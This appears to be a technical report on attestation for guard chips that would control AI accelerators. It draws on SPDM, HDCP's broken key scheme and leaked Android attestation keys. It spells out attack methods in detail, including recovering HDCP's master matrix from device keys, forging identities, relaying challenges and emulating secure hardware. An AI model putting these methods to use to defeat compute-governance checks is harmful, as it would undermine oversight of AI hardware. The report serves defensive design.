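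The accelerator chip's security depends on the wiring on the board. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the microcontroller and the accelerator is open to physical attack. An owner who took control of it could presumably load their own keys. They propose moving the microcontroller's functions onto the accelerator chip in later generations. That would remove the exposed link, but it would also eliminate the separate chip that Petrie and colleagues favoured in their interim report because outsiders could audit it more easily. To keep the guard separate, a designer has to put a checking circuit on the accelerator and have the two chips authenticate each other over the exposed wires.

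Research on other accelerators offers few answers that can be used as they are. *SoK*, a survey presented in 2026 by Wang, Huang and colleagues, compared 51 designs for protected computing on accelerators. Some place a separate security controller between the host and the accelerator, as a guard design would. The survey found that most of the 51 designs lack support essential for correct attestation.

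### Mutual authentication under SPDM

SPDM already provides for authentication in both directions. According to *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023), a responder using version 1.1 can answer a challenge and then indicate that it also wants to authenticate the requester. The two then swap roles, and the responder fetches the requester's certificates and sends its own challenge.

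The standard now discourages this method. Since version 1.2.0, according to *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026), it has advised devices to authenticate each other while they set up a secure session, which ties both identities to the session's keys. Two separate challenges show each device that the other was present at that moment, but connecting those identities to later traffic takes further steps.

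Device makers still choose whether to use mutual authentication. DMTF, an industry standards body, published version 1.4.0 of the standard in May 2025. That version provides information for enforcing a security policy but does not specify the policy. To require mutual authentication, a designer would have to make the accelerator end the exchange if its partner reports that it doesn't support it. The standard also allows a device to work with partners that use older minor versions, and both are then limited to what the older version offers. A false guard could exploit this by reporting that it supports only an old version.

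Old versions matter because researchers have found faults in them. In *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, Cremers, Dax and Naska searched a mathematical model of version 1.2 for possible attacks. A fuller analysis, *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2025), covered all of that version's modes and their interactions, and found a severe authentication flaw. The standard adopted the fixes the researchers proposed. An accelerator that uses SPDM to check its guard should therefore accept only corrected versions, and its designer should leave out any modes it does not need.

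### A minimal two-way exchange

An accelerator and a guard can authenticate each other and agree on a key in four messages. In the version below, *n*<sub>G</sub> and *n*<sub>A</sub> are fresh random numbers from the guard and the accelerator respectively, *b* and *a* are their one-off public values for key agreement, C is a certificate chain, and *h* is a firmware digest. m₁ means the whole of message 1, and so on.

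1. The guard sends *n*<sub>G</sub> and *b*.
2. The accelerator sends *n*<sub>A</sub>, *a*, C<sub>A</sub>, *h*<sub>A</sub> and a signature, σ<sub>A</sub> = Sign(accelerator's key, m₁ ‖ *n*<sub>A</sub> ‖ *a* ‖ C<sub>A</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>A</sub>).
3. The guard sends C<sub>G</sub>, *h*<sub>G</sub> and a signature, σ<sub>G</sub> = Sign(guard's key, m₁ ‖ m₂ ‖ C<sub>G</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>G</sub>). It adds an authentication code over everything so far, computed with a key derived from the shared secret.
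4. The accelerator checks the signature and the code, and replies with its own authentication code over m₁ ‖ m₂ ‖ m₃.

The accelerator's signature covers both random numbers, both key-exchange values, and the accelerator's own identity and firmware. The guard's signature covers the same items, plus the accelerator's signature and the guard's own identity and firmware. In practice, each signature would also cover a fixed label for the signer's role, so that nobody could reuse it in the opposite direction.

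The authentication codes prove that both sides have computed the same secret *s* from *a* and *b*. They also stop the owner from using a second certified guard to replace the first guard's certificate and signature in message 3. The replacement signature would be valid, so without the codes the accelerator would attribute the channel to the wrong guard. The second guard cannot produce the matching code because it does not know *s*.

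Both sides then derive the link key from the secret and a digest of the conversation:

link key = KDF(*s*, H(m₁ ‖ m₂ ‖ m₃ ‖ m₄))

Here H is the digest function and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and some other data into a key. If anyone alters a message in transit, the two sides compute different keys and the link does not work. The guard can use this channel to send the accelerator the keys for its other links, including NVLink. This would solve the "safe transport of keys" problem that Petrie and Aarne left open.

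The four messages correspond roughly to the SPDM messages KEY_EXCHANGE, KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP, FINISH and FINISH_RSP. Without σ<sub>G</sub> in message 3, authentication becomes one-way, as in Gu and colleagues' account of the H100. The accelerator would still agree on a strong key and encrypt its traffic, but would do so with any device that took the guard's place.

### Replay, relay and one channel

A fresh random challenge defeats recordings but not relays, because a genuine guard in another rack can sign the new number. If the guard also signs *a* and *b*, the relay cannot learn the link key. Cryptographers call this channel binding, because the attestation is valid only for the channel whose key-exchange values it covers. A false guard that passed all four messages through unchanged would only be forwarding them, without learning the key. If it replaced *b* with its own value, the accelerator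 would reject the genuine guard's signature.

Channel binding does not help if the guard only supplies keys, without carrying the traffic itself, and passes them to software on the host. A single genuine guard could then serve 72,000 accelerators if each exchange took 50 milliseconds and keys lasted an hour.

The accelerator's signature is useful here because it lets the guard identify which accelerator sent a request. A genuine guard could refuse requests from accelerators outside its own enclosure, or limit the number of accelerators it serves. Designers could also measure how long replies take, as makers of protected video links do.

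One commercial service has tried to limit relays by network address. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes the service, which pays anonymous owners of GPU servers to run other people's work. Like the owner of a guarded accelerator, these owners have a reason to cheat. About every 72 minutes, each server must answer a fresh random challenge. Its virtual machine places the GPU's signed report inside the processor's signed report, so one signature covers both. This is only as reliable as the processor's signature, which researchers have learned to forge with stolen keys.

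The service also ties each virtual machine to the internet address it first used, and a machine whose address changes becomes permanently unusable. Patidar and colleagues say this makes it harder to move a machine or replay its answers from elsewhere. However, many computers in a building can share one address, and an owner can route traffic from a distant site through it. Tying a guard to an address would therefore give little protection against a relay between neighbouring racks.

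### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves only that somebody used the matching secret key, and a laptop with a copy of the key can sign as well as the original chip. In a genuine GPU, start-up code that nobody can change computes a digest of the next piece of firmware before running it, and the firmware never gains access to the device key. A verifier can trust the digest because the key and the code that computes the digest are in the same chip. Someone who has extracted the key can sign any digest, including the approved ones, which are easy to find because Nvidia's service supplies them to every verifier.

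How much a thief can do depends on which key they steal. Someone who steals an attestation key can pose as one device running one version of the firmware. The maker can then release new firmware, from which every genuine device derives a new attestation key, and tell checkers to reject the old version. Someone who steals the fused device key can sign certificates for any number of new attestation keys and claim any firmware version, including ones released after the theft. New firmware does not change the fuses, so the maker has to revoke the device. Someone who steals the key of the authority that certifies devices can create certified identities for devices that do not exist.

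The GC200's designers tried to reduce the risk of secrets being stolen at the factory. The chip's microcontroller generates its own secret the first time it starts, stores it in memory that later software cannot read, and never reveals it, even to the manufacturer. The factory collects only the public keys and certifies them. A thief therefore has no list of device secrets to copy, but could still try to steal the key used for certification.

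A signature from a genuine guard has limits too. The signed report identifies the firmware the guard loaded, which may contain a flaw. Unless the digests also cover the policy settings, a guard with approved firmware could pass the check while running a policy that permits everything. The report also describes the guard only at the moment of signing, so Patidar and colleagues repeat the check throughout the day.

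### The accelerator as checker

To check its guard, an accelerator needs to store little more than a digest of the guard maker's root key, which takes 48 bytes with a common digest function. With a certificate chain like Nvidia's, the accelerator would verify four signatures on certificates and one on the guard's message each time it starts. Even a small security processor could do this in well under a second. If the accelerator were paired with a single guard, the way Apple pairs components, it could store a digest of that guard's public key instead of checking a chain.

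The accelerator could check a guard against a register of all genuine guards without storing the register. The maker would combine the entries in pairs, compute a digest of each pair, and repeat until one digest remained, which takes 17 rounds for 100,000 guards. The accelerator would store only the final digest, and each guard would present 17 intermediate digests, or 816 bytes, to prove that its entry was included. The maker would have to sign a new final digest whenever it added guards, and anyone who stole the signing key could add false ones.

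| What the accelerator needs | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A device key, random numbers and key agreement | Nvidia's GPUs have them |
| Circuits that verify signatures | Nvidia's GPUs use them to check their own firmware |
| A stored root key for guards | Gu and colleagues describe none |
| A check of the partner's signature during key exchange | SPDM provides for it, but Gu and colleagues describe no such check by the GPU |
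| Encryption of host and accelerator links | Nvidia encrypts PCIe transfers, and on Blackwell also NVLink |
| Refusal to run over unencrypted links | Administrators can switch Nvidia's encryption off |
| Up-to-date revocation information | The customer's verifier obtains it from Nvidia, but the GPU does not |

Much of the missing software exists elsewhere. Chromium, Google's open-source project, has an SPDM function that verifies the requester's signature in the FINISH message. The CHIPS Alliance, which develops Caliptra, an open-source security block for processors, documents a responder whose final message binds each party's identity to the exchanged keys. SPDM has also become an international standard, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* lists mutual authentication among its mechanisms.

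Nvidia might be able to add a partner check to existing GPUs through a firmware update, because each driver release includes the firmware for the GPU's control processor. But the owner chooses which release to install, and older releases have valid Nvidia signatures, so an owner could keep using one that lacks the check. To prevent this, the GPU's permanent start-up code would have to reject old versions and refuse to run the chip with encryption switched off. An update could not rewrite that code on chips already sold.

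Revocation is harder to add, because the accelerator has no outside connection of its own. It could generate a random number at each start and require the guard's maker to sign that number together with the guard's current status. The owner would have to pass the request on but could not substitute an old answer. A chip that ran for months without a restart would need to repeat the request at intervals. The accelerator could then reject a stolen key once the maker knew of the theft, and it would not need a trusted clock. However, every accelerator would depend on the maker's service, so an outage or a political dispute could stop a data centre from restarting.

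## HDCP, a video link whose master key leaked

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen. Intel created the system, and a licensing company, Digital Content Protection LLC, issues secret keys to the makers of players, set-top boxes and televisions. A player sends protected video only to a device that proves it holds such keys. In a link-key design, the accelerator would check the guard processor as the player checks the television. The adversaries are also similar, since someone who wants to copy a film owns both the player and the television and can connect anything between them.

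### How two sums give one key

Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2003), a draft specification for version 1.1, gives each device a public identifier and 40 secret 56-bit numbers. The identifier, called a key selection vector, is 40 bits long, and exactly 20 of those bits are ones.

When a player and a television connect, they exchange vectors. The player finds the 20 positions where the television's vector has a one, and adds up its own secret numbers at those positions. The television does the same with the player's vector. Each keeps only the last 56 bits of its total. If both devices have genuine keys, these 56-bit results are equal, although neither device has revealed a secret number.

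The player also sends a fresh random number. Each device feeds this number and its total into a cipher, which produces a session key and a 16-bit check value, and the television must return the check value. An impostor would guess it correctly once in 65,536 attempts on average, but still could not decrypt the picture without the session key. The player requests a new check value about every two seconds, so it would soon detect if somebody swapped the television for another device.

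The totals agree because the licensing company computes all the secret numbers from one master secret. This can be written as a square table of numbers, or matrix, *S*, with 40 rows and 40 columns. In the simplest version *S* is symmetric, so the entry in row *i*, column *j* equals the entry in row *j*, column *i*. If *v*<sub>A</sub> is the player's public vector, its secret numbers are

*u*<sub>A</sub> = *S* *v*<sub>A</sub>

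which means that the company adds together the 20 columns of *S* that the vector selects. The television's secret numbers, *u*<sub>B</sub>, come from its own vector *v*<sub>B</sub> in the same way. The player's total is then the sum of all the entries of *S* whose row is selected by *v*<sub>B</sub> and whose column is selected by *v*<sub>A</sub>. The television's total is the sum of the entries whose row is selected by *v*<sub>A</sub> and whose column is selected by *v*<sub>B</sub>. Because *S* is symmetric, both sums contain the same 400 numbers. (The sums would also agree for a matrix that was not symmetric, if the company made players' keys from *S* and televisions' keys from *S* with its rows and columns exchanged.)

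### A toy version with three numbers

Suppose that each device has three secret numbers instead of 40, that all arithmetic keeps only the last digit, and that a vector may be any string of three binary digits except 000. The company's secret matrix has the rows (2, 7, 4), (7, 1, 5) and (4, 5, 8). It issues keys to three devices:

| Device | Public vector | Columns added | Secret numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
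| A | 110 | First and second | 9, 8, 9 |
| B | 011 | Second and third | 1, 6, 3 |
| C | 111 | All three | 3, 3, 7 |

When A connects to B, it adds its second and third numbers, because B's vector has ones in those positions, and gets 8 + 9 = 17, which becomes 7. B adds its first and second numbers and gets 1 + 6 = 7.

An attacker who extracts the secret numbers from all three devices can recover the whole matrix. The vectors of C and A differ only in the third position, so subtracting A's numbers from C's gives the third column. The differences are −6, −5 and −2, and adding ten to each gives 4, 5 and 8. Subtracting B's numbers from C's gives the first column, (2, 7, 4), and subtracting that column from A's numbers gives the second, (7, 1, 5).

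With the matrix, the attacker can create a device that the company never licensed. For the unused vector 101, the first and third columns add up to the secret numbers 6, 2 and 2. If this forged device, D, connects to A, A computes 9 + 9 = 18, which becomes 8, and D computes 6 + 2 = 8. Because the results match, A cannot detect that D's keys did not come from the company.

### Forty keys are enough

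Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues (2001), in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, showed that the full system fails in the same way. Given the keys of 40 devices whose vectors are sufficiently different from one another, a desktop computer can recover the master secret in seconds. The licensing company had not published how it generated keys, but Crosby and colleagues proved that the attack works regardless, because any method that makes the two sums agree for every pair of devices must behave like a matrix.

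Forty devices chosen at random have about a 30% chance of being suitable. The chance that a collection includes a suitable set of 40 is 94% with 44 devices and 99.9% with 50. Devices disclose their vectors to anything that connects to them, so an attacker could check whether a collection was suitable before opening any device.

An attacker could get the keys by taking apart 40 devices or reverse-engineering 40 video programs, but buying them may have been cheapest. Under the licence agreement that Crosby and colleagues cite, a manufacturer could obtain 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, or $1.60 a set. The company was in effect selling every licensee enough keys to work out its master secret.

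Anyone with the matrix can also work out the secret numbers of an existing device from its public vector. They can therefore clone a television without touching it, or derive the session key for a connection between two genuine devices by listening to the exchange of vectors. A stolen provisioning key would allow neither attack in a certificate-based system whose guards generated their own device keys.

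Crosby and colleagues considered a version of HDCP in which the company signed each device's vector, and found that this would only stop attackers from creating new identities. An attacker could still copy a genuine device's certificate and compute the matching secret numbers. Any guard design has the same weakness if the factory calculates every device's secret from one master secret and a serial number. A sound derivation function would prevent attackers from using device keys to recover the master secret, but anyone who stole the master secret could still clone every guard.

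HDCP's designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, so they ruled out standard public-key methods. The scheme they used instead was very similar to one Rolf Blom had published in the 1980s, and Blom had recognised the danger that users would pool their keys. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure design using standard methods would fit in 30,000 gates. At about four transistors per gate, that is roughly 120,000 transistors, less than 0.001% of the number in an H100, so the designer of an accelerator has no comparable reason to avoid public-key cryptography.

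### From warning to working hardware

Public warnings came nine years before the master key leaked. Crosby (2001) circulated a first note, *Apparent HDCP authentication protocol weaknesses*, on 9 May 2001. Later that year, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson told IT World Canada (2001) that an experienced person could recover the master key in about two weeks. He withheld his method for fear of prosecution or a lawsuit under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law. Crosby and his colleagues presented their paper in November and recommended that the industry abandon HDCP.

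The industry kept HDCP. *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, found no sign that the paper had changed Hollywood's plans for high-definition television. By then, a replacement would have had to work with the equipment already in people's homes or make it obsolete.

In September 2010 somebody posted the master key on Pastebin, a text-sharing website. Intel tested it, and its spokesman, Tom Waldrop, confirmed that it could produce device keys that worked with genuine ones (Engadget, *Confirmed*). Although people commonly call this a leak, Waldrop said Intel believed that somebody had generated the key with a computer and that nobody inside had leaked it (Mastis, 2010, *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key for Blu-ray Is Real*). That explanation would fit the 2001 analysis, but Intel's statement does not establish where the device keys came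 from.

Intel played down the practical risk because an attacker would need hardware to use the key. According to idw, a German science news service, the company said making a compatible chip would be highly complex and expensive. Intel also threatened to sue anyone who produced an unlicensed device.

About a year later, Lomb and Güneysu (2011) of Ruhr University Bochum decrypted HDCP video without a custom chip. *Decrypting HDCP-protected Video Streams Using Reconfigurable Hardware* describes how they put HDCP's cryptography and the necessary video processing on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that its user can rewire with software. They connected the FPGA board between a Blu-ray player and a television, and The Register (2011) reported that neither device detected it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel HDCP Cracked Using $350 Hardware Kit* quotes Güneysu as putting the cost of materials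 at €200 and gives the board's list price as $349.

A second project used the master key to alter the picture. *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* describes an open-source device that sits on the cable, stays synchronized with the encrypted stream and replaces individual pixels with its own encrypted ones. HDCP does not check the integrity of the video, so the television displays the altered picture. The device never decrypts the original video, and both genuine devices stay in place.

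If guards and accelerators used a scheme like HDCP 1.x, an owner who knew the master matrix could leave the genuine guard connected and alter its messages on the way to the accelerator. Adding an authentication code to each packet would not help if the code's key came from the same sum. The one-off values in the two-way exchange described earlier prevent this.

The price of a false guard could differ from the Bochum price. A video cable carries far less data than NVLink, so an emulator that had to encrypt all of an accelerator's traffic would need faster hardware. An emulator that only handed out link keys could run on a very cheap computer. A legal threat like Intel's would also be less effective against false guards. A lawsuit can stop a company from selling copying devices in shops, but an owner who builds false guards for its own data centre doesn't have to advertise them, and a state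 can ignore a patent or licence claim.

### Revocation lists carried with films

HDCP's designers expected thieves to extract keys from some devices. If the licensing company learns of such a theft, it adds the device's vector to a signed revocation list, and players refuse to send video to any device on the list. Discs and broadcasts carry the lists along with the content. The ATSC television standard *System Renewability Message Transport* (2021) specifies how broadcasters transmit them.

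This gets up-to-date lists to players that may never connect to the internet, because owners want to watch new films and each new disc can carry the latest list. Guard designs have the same delivery problem. A designer could attach the lists to something the accelerator's owner needs, such as a licence renewal without which the chip stops working. An alternative is to use certificates that expire soon after issue, as some Android phones do.

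A revocation list works against a clone. If somebody copies one television's keys into 5,000 devices, they all present the same vector, and one entry on the list blocks them all. That entry also blocks the original television, whose owner may have done nothing wrong.

The revocation list doesn't work against someone who has the master matrix. There are about 138 billion vectors with 20 ones and 20 zeros, so if the licensing company blocks one forged identity, the forger can pick another and compute its secret numbers with a few hundred additions. An emulator could do this automatically each time it was switched on. Later HDCP devices are required to store only 944 revoked identities, although the format allows extensions. A forger who used a new identity every day would fill that list in less than three years if the company found and listed every one.

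The forger might not even need a new identity. Crosby and colleagues described a false receiver that returns the player's own vector. Version 1.x does not require the player to check for this, and the company cannot block that vector without blocking a genuine player. The attack works only if players and televisions get their keys from the same symmetric matrix, and a player could defeat it by comparing the vector it receives with its own. A guarded accelerator should likewise reject a partner that presents the accelerator's own identity.

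Players also depend on other devices to report which devices receive the video. A repeater, such as a home-cinema amplifier, passes video to several screens and must send the player a list of all their vectors. To prove that it compiled the list, it includes a code based on the secret it shares with the player. A repeater with forged keys could leave the copying device off the list and compute a valid code for the shorter version. The guards in flexHEG clusters would similarly depend on one another's reports when they count the computation that went into a model.

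A register of genuine devices, like the one suggested for guards, would do little to protect HDCP 1.x, because anyone with the matrix could take any vector from the register and compute the matching secret numbers.

Whoever controls the revocation list also has power over device owners. According to Crosby and colleagues, the HDCP licence let the company revoke a device if its keys had leaked or if the US National Security Agency requested it. A government that bought guarded accelerators from abroad would want to know who could switch them off, and might refuse a design that gave a foreign agency such a right.

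### Signed certificates in HDCP 2

The licensing company published HDCP 2.0 in October 2008, almost two years before the master key appeared. The new generation replaces the matrix with standard public-key cryptography. Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System Interface Independent Adaptation* (2012), the specification for version 2.2, gives every receiver its own key pair and a certificate signed by the company.

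A connection goes through these stages:

1. The player sends a random number, and the television replies with its certificate.
2. The player checks the company's signature and looks for the television's identifier on the revocation list.
3. The player generates a random 128-bit master key for this pair of devices and encrypts it with the television's public key.
4. The television decrypts the master key and returns a code that only someone who knows it could compute.
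5. The player sends a second challenge and requires a correct answer within seven milliseconds.
6. The player sends the session key, encrypted under a key that both devices have derived from the master key.

Collecting the secret keys of 40 televisions, or even 40 million, does not help an attacker recover the company's signing key. Each stolen key lets the attacker clone one television, and the company can revoke that key. To create unlimited new identities, the attacker must steal the signing key, which no player or television contains.

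| Secret obtained | What the holder can do | Effect of a revocation list |
|---|---|---|
| One device's numbers, HDCP 1.x | Clone that device | Blocks the clones and the original |
| The master matrix, HDCP 1.x | Clone any device, create new identities, read any link | Blocks one identity at a time |
| One receiver's secret key, HDCP 2 | Clone that receiver | Blocks the clones and the original |
| The company's signing key, HDCP 2 | Certify new receivers and sign false revocation lists | None, because the holder can issue new lists |

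The last row follows from the specification's use of a single public key to verify both certificates and revocation lists, which means a thief with the signing key could forge both. A player replaces its stored list only if the new one has a higher version number, which prevents an owner from restoring an old list. The version number is 16 bits long, so a forged list with the highest possible version, 65,535, would prevent the player from ever accepting a genuine update. A guard design should use separate keys for certifying and revoking devices, and keep a way to replace each key.

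### What HDCP 2 left exposed

The television still does not check the player. The cryptographer Matthew Green showed in *Reposted* (2012) how this contributed to a serious flaw in version 2.1. To save time on later connections, the player keeps the master key it agreed with a television. In HDCP this is called pairing, but the word has a weaker meaning than in guard designs, because either device may still work with others. Because some televisions have no secure memory for the key, the television encrypts its copy and gives it to the player to store.

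The encryption was safe only if the television never used the same starting value twice, and the player chose that value. Since anyone could pose as a player, an attacker who recorded a session and later connected to the television could recover that session's master key without damaging either device or using stolen credentials. Martin Kaiser confirmed the problem on a Samsung television and a Samsung phone. Green withdrew his post for about three weeks so that manufacturers could respond, and the licensing company issued version 2.2, in which the starting value includes a random number from each device.

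Guards would face the same risk if they responded to any device that connected to them. An owner could then send a guard millions of carefully chosen messages and study the replies. Mutual attestation limits this, because the guard can refuse to continue until the connected device proves it is a genuine accelerator.

Green also found a flaw in the seven-millisecond check. Slow televisions are allowed to compute their answer before the clock starts, so the specification has two forms of the check. In version 2.1 of the specification, the devices did not authenticate the messages they used to choose between the two. An attacker on the link could make the player expect one form and the television the other, and so gain unlimited time to fetch the answer from a television on another continent. Alon Ziv of the security company Discretix had found this flaw earlier. Version 2.2 changed the check.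 According to Synopsys, which sells HDCP circuit designs, the check needed another correction in July 2021, and suppliers had up to 18 months to comply.

All HDCP 2 devices also contain the same 128-bit secret, which they combine with the session key to encrypt video. The licensing company gives it to every licensed manufacturer. The secret makes a first attack harder, because a cloner needs it as well as a receiver's own key. However, one leak would expose it for every device, and a revocation list cannot remove it.

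HDCP 1.x remains in use alongside the newer version. Under the specification, a repeater may send Type 0 content to any HDCP device, including those that use version 1.x, but must not send Type 1 content to 1.x devices. A device with keys forged from the 2010 matrix can therefore still receive Type 0 content, even if the original player and the repeater both use version 2.2. An accelerator that accepted an older kind of guard, so that customers could keep their existing servers, would have the same weakness as one that accepted old versions of SPDM.

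### A timing check on one board

HDCP's seven-millisecond time limit is meant to prevent a relay, but a signal can travel about 1,400 kilometres through cable in that time. A television that answered instantly could therefore be 700 kilometres from the player. A limit this long would not stop a data centre's owner from relaying challenges to a guard in another rack.

A guard and an accelerator on the same board could use a much tighter limit, because a signal's round trip between devices ten centimetres apart takes about one nanosecond. The guard's computation takes much longer than that, but HDCP's precomputed version suggests how to keep it out of the measurement. Both devices compute a 256-bit code in advance from their shared secret and a fresh random number. The player then starts its timer and sends half of the code, and the television checks that half and returns the other. An attacker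 cannot get the second half early, because the genuine device releases it only after receiving the first.

Suppose a dedicated circuit in the guard always takes 10 nanoseconds to compare the first half and begin its reply, and the accelerator allows 20 nanoseconds in total. A signal can travel two metres in the remaining 10 nanoseconds, so the guard could be at most one metre away. This would rule out a relay to another rack and many relays within the same rack. The owner could still share one genuine guard among a few neighbouring accelerators, but not among the tens of thousands that an unrestricted relay might serve.

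The designers would probably need separate wires for the exchange, because messages on an ordinary PCIe link take hundreds of nanoseconds and the delay varies. They would also have to protect the clock. If the accelerator timed the exchange with a clock signal from the circuit board, the owner could run that clock at half speed. The limit of 20 nanoseconds would then become 40, and the guard could be three metres away. An oscillator inside the accelerator would be harder to manipulate, but its speed changes somewhat with temperature and voltage, so the limit would need a margin. The owner might also recover a few nanoseconds by running the distant guard faster than normal.

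Even an accurate timing check would not expose a clone or emulator installed on the board in place of the genuine guard, because the replacement could answer as quickly as the original.

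## Android phones and the leaked keys that let software pose as secure hardware

Some Android owners run software that poses as their phone's secure hardware. They may have altered the operating system to gain more control over the phone, and still want a banking app to accept the phone. The software signs its answers with an attestation key that leaked from a phone maker, so to the bank's server they appear to come from a genuine, unaltered phone. An emulated guard processor would work in much the same way.

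The motives are similar too. According to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide for companies that rely on these checks, leaked keys are of little use to criminals who spread malware widely, because they would need a steady supply of keys that still worked. The keys are most useful to someone who controls the device, as an accelerator's owner would.

### How a phone proves where a key is kept

Android, Google's operating system, lets apps create secret keys inside secure hardware, which is either an isolated part of the phone's main processor or a separate security chip. Originally an app's server could not verify that a key was really there, because it had only the phone's software to go by. Android 7.0 introduced key attestation, in which the secure hardware signs a certificate describing the key. Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* lists the certificate's contents.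 A typical check runs as follows:

1. The app's server sends a fresh random challenge.
2. The app asks Android to create a key pair and passes on the challenge.
3. The secure hardware creates the key pair and writes a certificate for the public key. The certificate contains the challenge and the type of hardware that holds the key. It also records whether the phone is locked against unapproved operating systems, whether the installed system passed its start-up check, and how recent its security updates are.
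4. The hardware signs the certificate with its attestation key and adds a certificate chain that leads to a Google root key.
5. The server verifies the signatures and the root, looks for revoked certificates, and compares the challenge and the description with what it expects.

Google's Android Developers guide *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns programmers not to perform the last step on the phone itself, because a compromised operating system could make a false certificate appear valid. The accelerator in a guard design has no separate server it can trust, so it has to perform the check in circuits the owner cannot alter.

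Google also warns about chains with extra certificates. Someone with a genuine attested key can use it to sign a further certificate that falsely describes another key. The server must therefore trust only the description nearest the root. An accelerator could prevent this attack by accepting only chains of a fixed length.

Phones that launched before Android 7.0 may produce the same kind of certificate in software, signed with a key published in Android's source code. Anyone can copy that key, so a server that doesn't check the root certificate would accept a certificate made on any computer. Google's hardware attestation keys give better assurance, but only while they stay secret.

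### One key in 100,000 phones

Google used to create the attestation keys and send them to phone makers to install in the factory. From Android 8.0, makers had to install one in every phone (Barnes and Willden, *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, 2019). These were batch keys, meaning that the secure hardware in many phones held the same key.

To protect privacy, Android's compatibility rules required makers to share each attestation key among enough phones that it could not serve as a permanent identifier. If each phone had its own key, two apps could compare certificates and recognise the same phone, even if its owner used a different name in each app. The Android Open Source Project's *Android 15* gives one acceptable method, which was to use a single key for a model until the maker had produced at least 100,000 units. Under that method, a model that sold a million units could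 have at most ten keys. The certificates also carry the same serial number and subject name on every phone.

Guard processors need this protection less, because Aarne and Petrie's proposed registry would already list every device and its owner. A guard maker could therefore give each guard its own key from the start.

### How keys leak

A keybox contains an attestation key and its certificate chain. Many makers store it as an encrypted file that only one phone's secure hardware can decrypt, so a copy is useless elsewhere. But the software for provisioning phones commonly has a test mode that accepts unencrypted keyboxes. If a maker or supplier uses an unencrypted keybox outside testing, somebody can copy the file from a phone and use the key anywhere.

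Google forbids unencrypted keyboxes in phones on sale. However, A-SIT Plus notes that fully automated checks for them are generally impractical, so Google relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances. A-SIT Plus also rejects the claim that every factory-installed key is likely to leak, because many older phones store their keys in ways that resist copying.

With a leaked keybox, the emulator can report that the phone is locked and its operating system is approved when neither is true. The user needs only a copy of the keybox file and control of the operating system on their own phone, not a laboratory or access to the phone the key came from.

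People trade keyboxes online. A-SIT Plus regards many of the offers as scams, because Google has already revoked the key or will do so shortly after the sale. Some sellers charge extra for keys that they say will last for months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises scepticism about this claim.

### What revocation does to honest phones

Google publishes an online list of attestation certificates that servers should no longer accept. In 2019 this list replaced a system in which each certificate contained the address of its own revocation list. Each entry gives the certificate's serial number and whether it is permanently revoked or temporarily suspended, and may include a reason, such as a leaked key or a software flaw. A server that doesn't check the list will keep accepting leaked keys.

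Google finds leaks by analysing attestations in use, by searching social media and other public sites, and through reports from security researchers. It typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, according to Android Developers. A widely traded keybox lasts between a few days and a couple of weeks, according to community reports cited by A-SIT Plus. Google gives no total for the keys it has revoked.

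A leaked key can keep working longer if it attracts less attention. In *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026), the security company Licel claims that it detects misused keyboxes an average of two months before they would otherwise be discovered. Licel sells this information and has not shown how it arrived at the figure. It also says that some leaked keyboxes were still passing Google's checks in August 2026.

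Revoking a batch key also cuts off honest owners whose phones share it. If 500 people misused a key installed in 100,000 phones, revoking it would affect about 200 honest owners for every dishonest one. Those honest owners could lose access to services such as Google Pay, and XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* notes that they could not repair the phone themselves.

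In 2019 Barnes and Willden wrote that exposed keys "must be immediately revoked to protect users". But under its current policy, Google usually delays revocation if it can first give the affected phones new keys securely, and it considers how much disruption revocation would cause. Emulators that use the exposed keys continue to work during the delay.

Revoking a leaked key would be a harder decision for a guard maker that used batch keys. Guards bought together for one data centre might all come from one batch, so revoking its key could stop 100,000 accelerators at a single site. Honest owners would then have the same reason as dishonest ones to keep the revocation list from reaching their accelerators. The maker would be under pressure to wait until it had replaced the key in every genuine guard, and a thief could use the stolen key in the meantime.

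### Certificates delivered after sale

Google's replacement for factory-installed attestation keys, Remote Key Provisioning, became available with Android 12. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, gave two main reasons for the change. Google wanted to be able to restore trust in a phone after a compromise, and it wanted to stop factories from handling secret attestation keys. The system works in these stages:

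1. Each phone's secure hardware derives a key pair from a secret that is unique to that phone.
2. The maker reads out the public key in the factory and uploads it to Google. The secret key stays in the hardware.
3. After sale, the secure hardware generates a supply of new attestation keys.
4. Google's server sends a challenge. The hardware puts the challenge and the new public keys into a request, and signs it with a key derived from the phone's secret.
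5. The server checks the request against the public key from the factory and returns certificates for the new keys.
6. The phone assigns a different attestation key to each app, and requests more when the certificates expire or the supply runs low.

Bires expected the certificates to last up to two months. By August 2026, according to Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026), phones were changing their keys every 14 days. Frequent changes and separate keys for each app protect privacy without a batch key.

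As with the GC200, a thief in the factory would find only public keys. If Google discovers a flaw in a phone's secure software, its server can withhold certificates until the owner installs a corrected version, after which the phone can return to normal. Google can also revoke one phone's key without affecting other phones. According to Google's developer guide, leaks of attestation keys affect only the older system.

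The list of uploaded public keys also works as a register of genuine phones. A counterfeiter would need to get any new device key into Google's database before the server would certify anything. The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* describes an alternative in which the maker signs a certificate for each phone's public key instead of uploading it. This reintroduces a provisioning key that thieves could steal. Google prefers uploads and requires makers that sign certificates to pass an audit of their factory security, signing equipment and plans for handling a breach.

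### If a phone's own key is extracted

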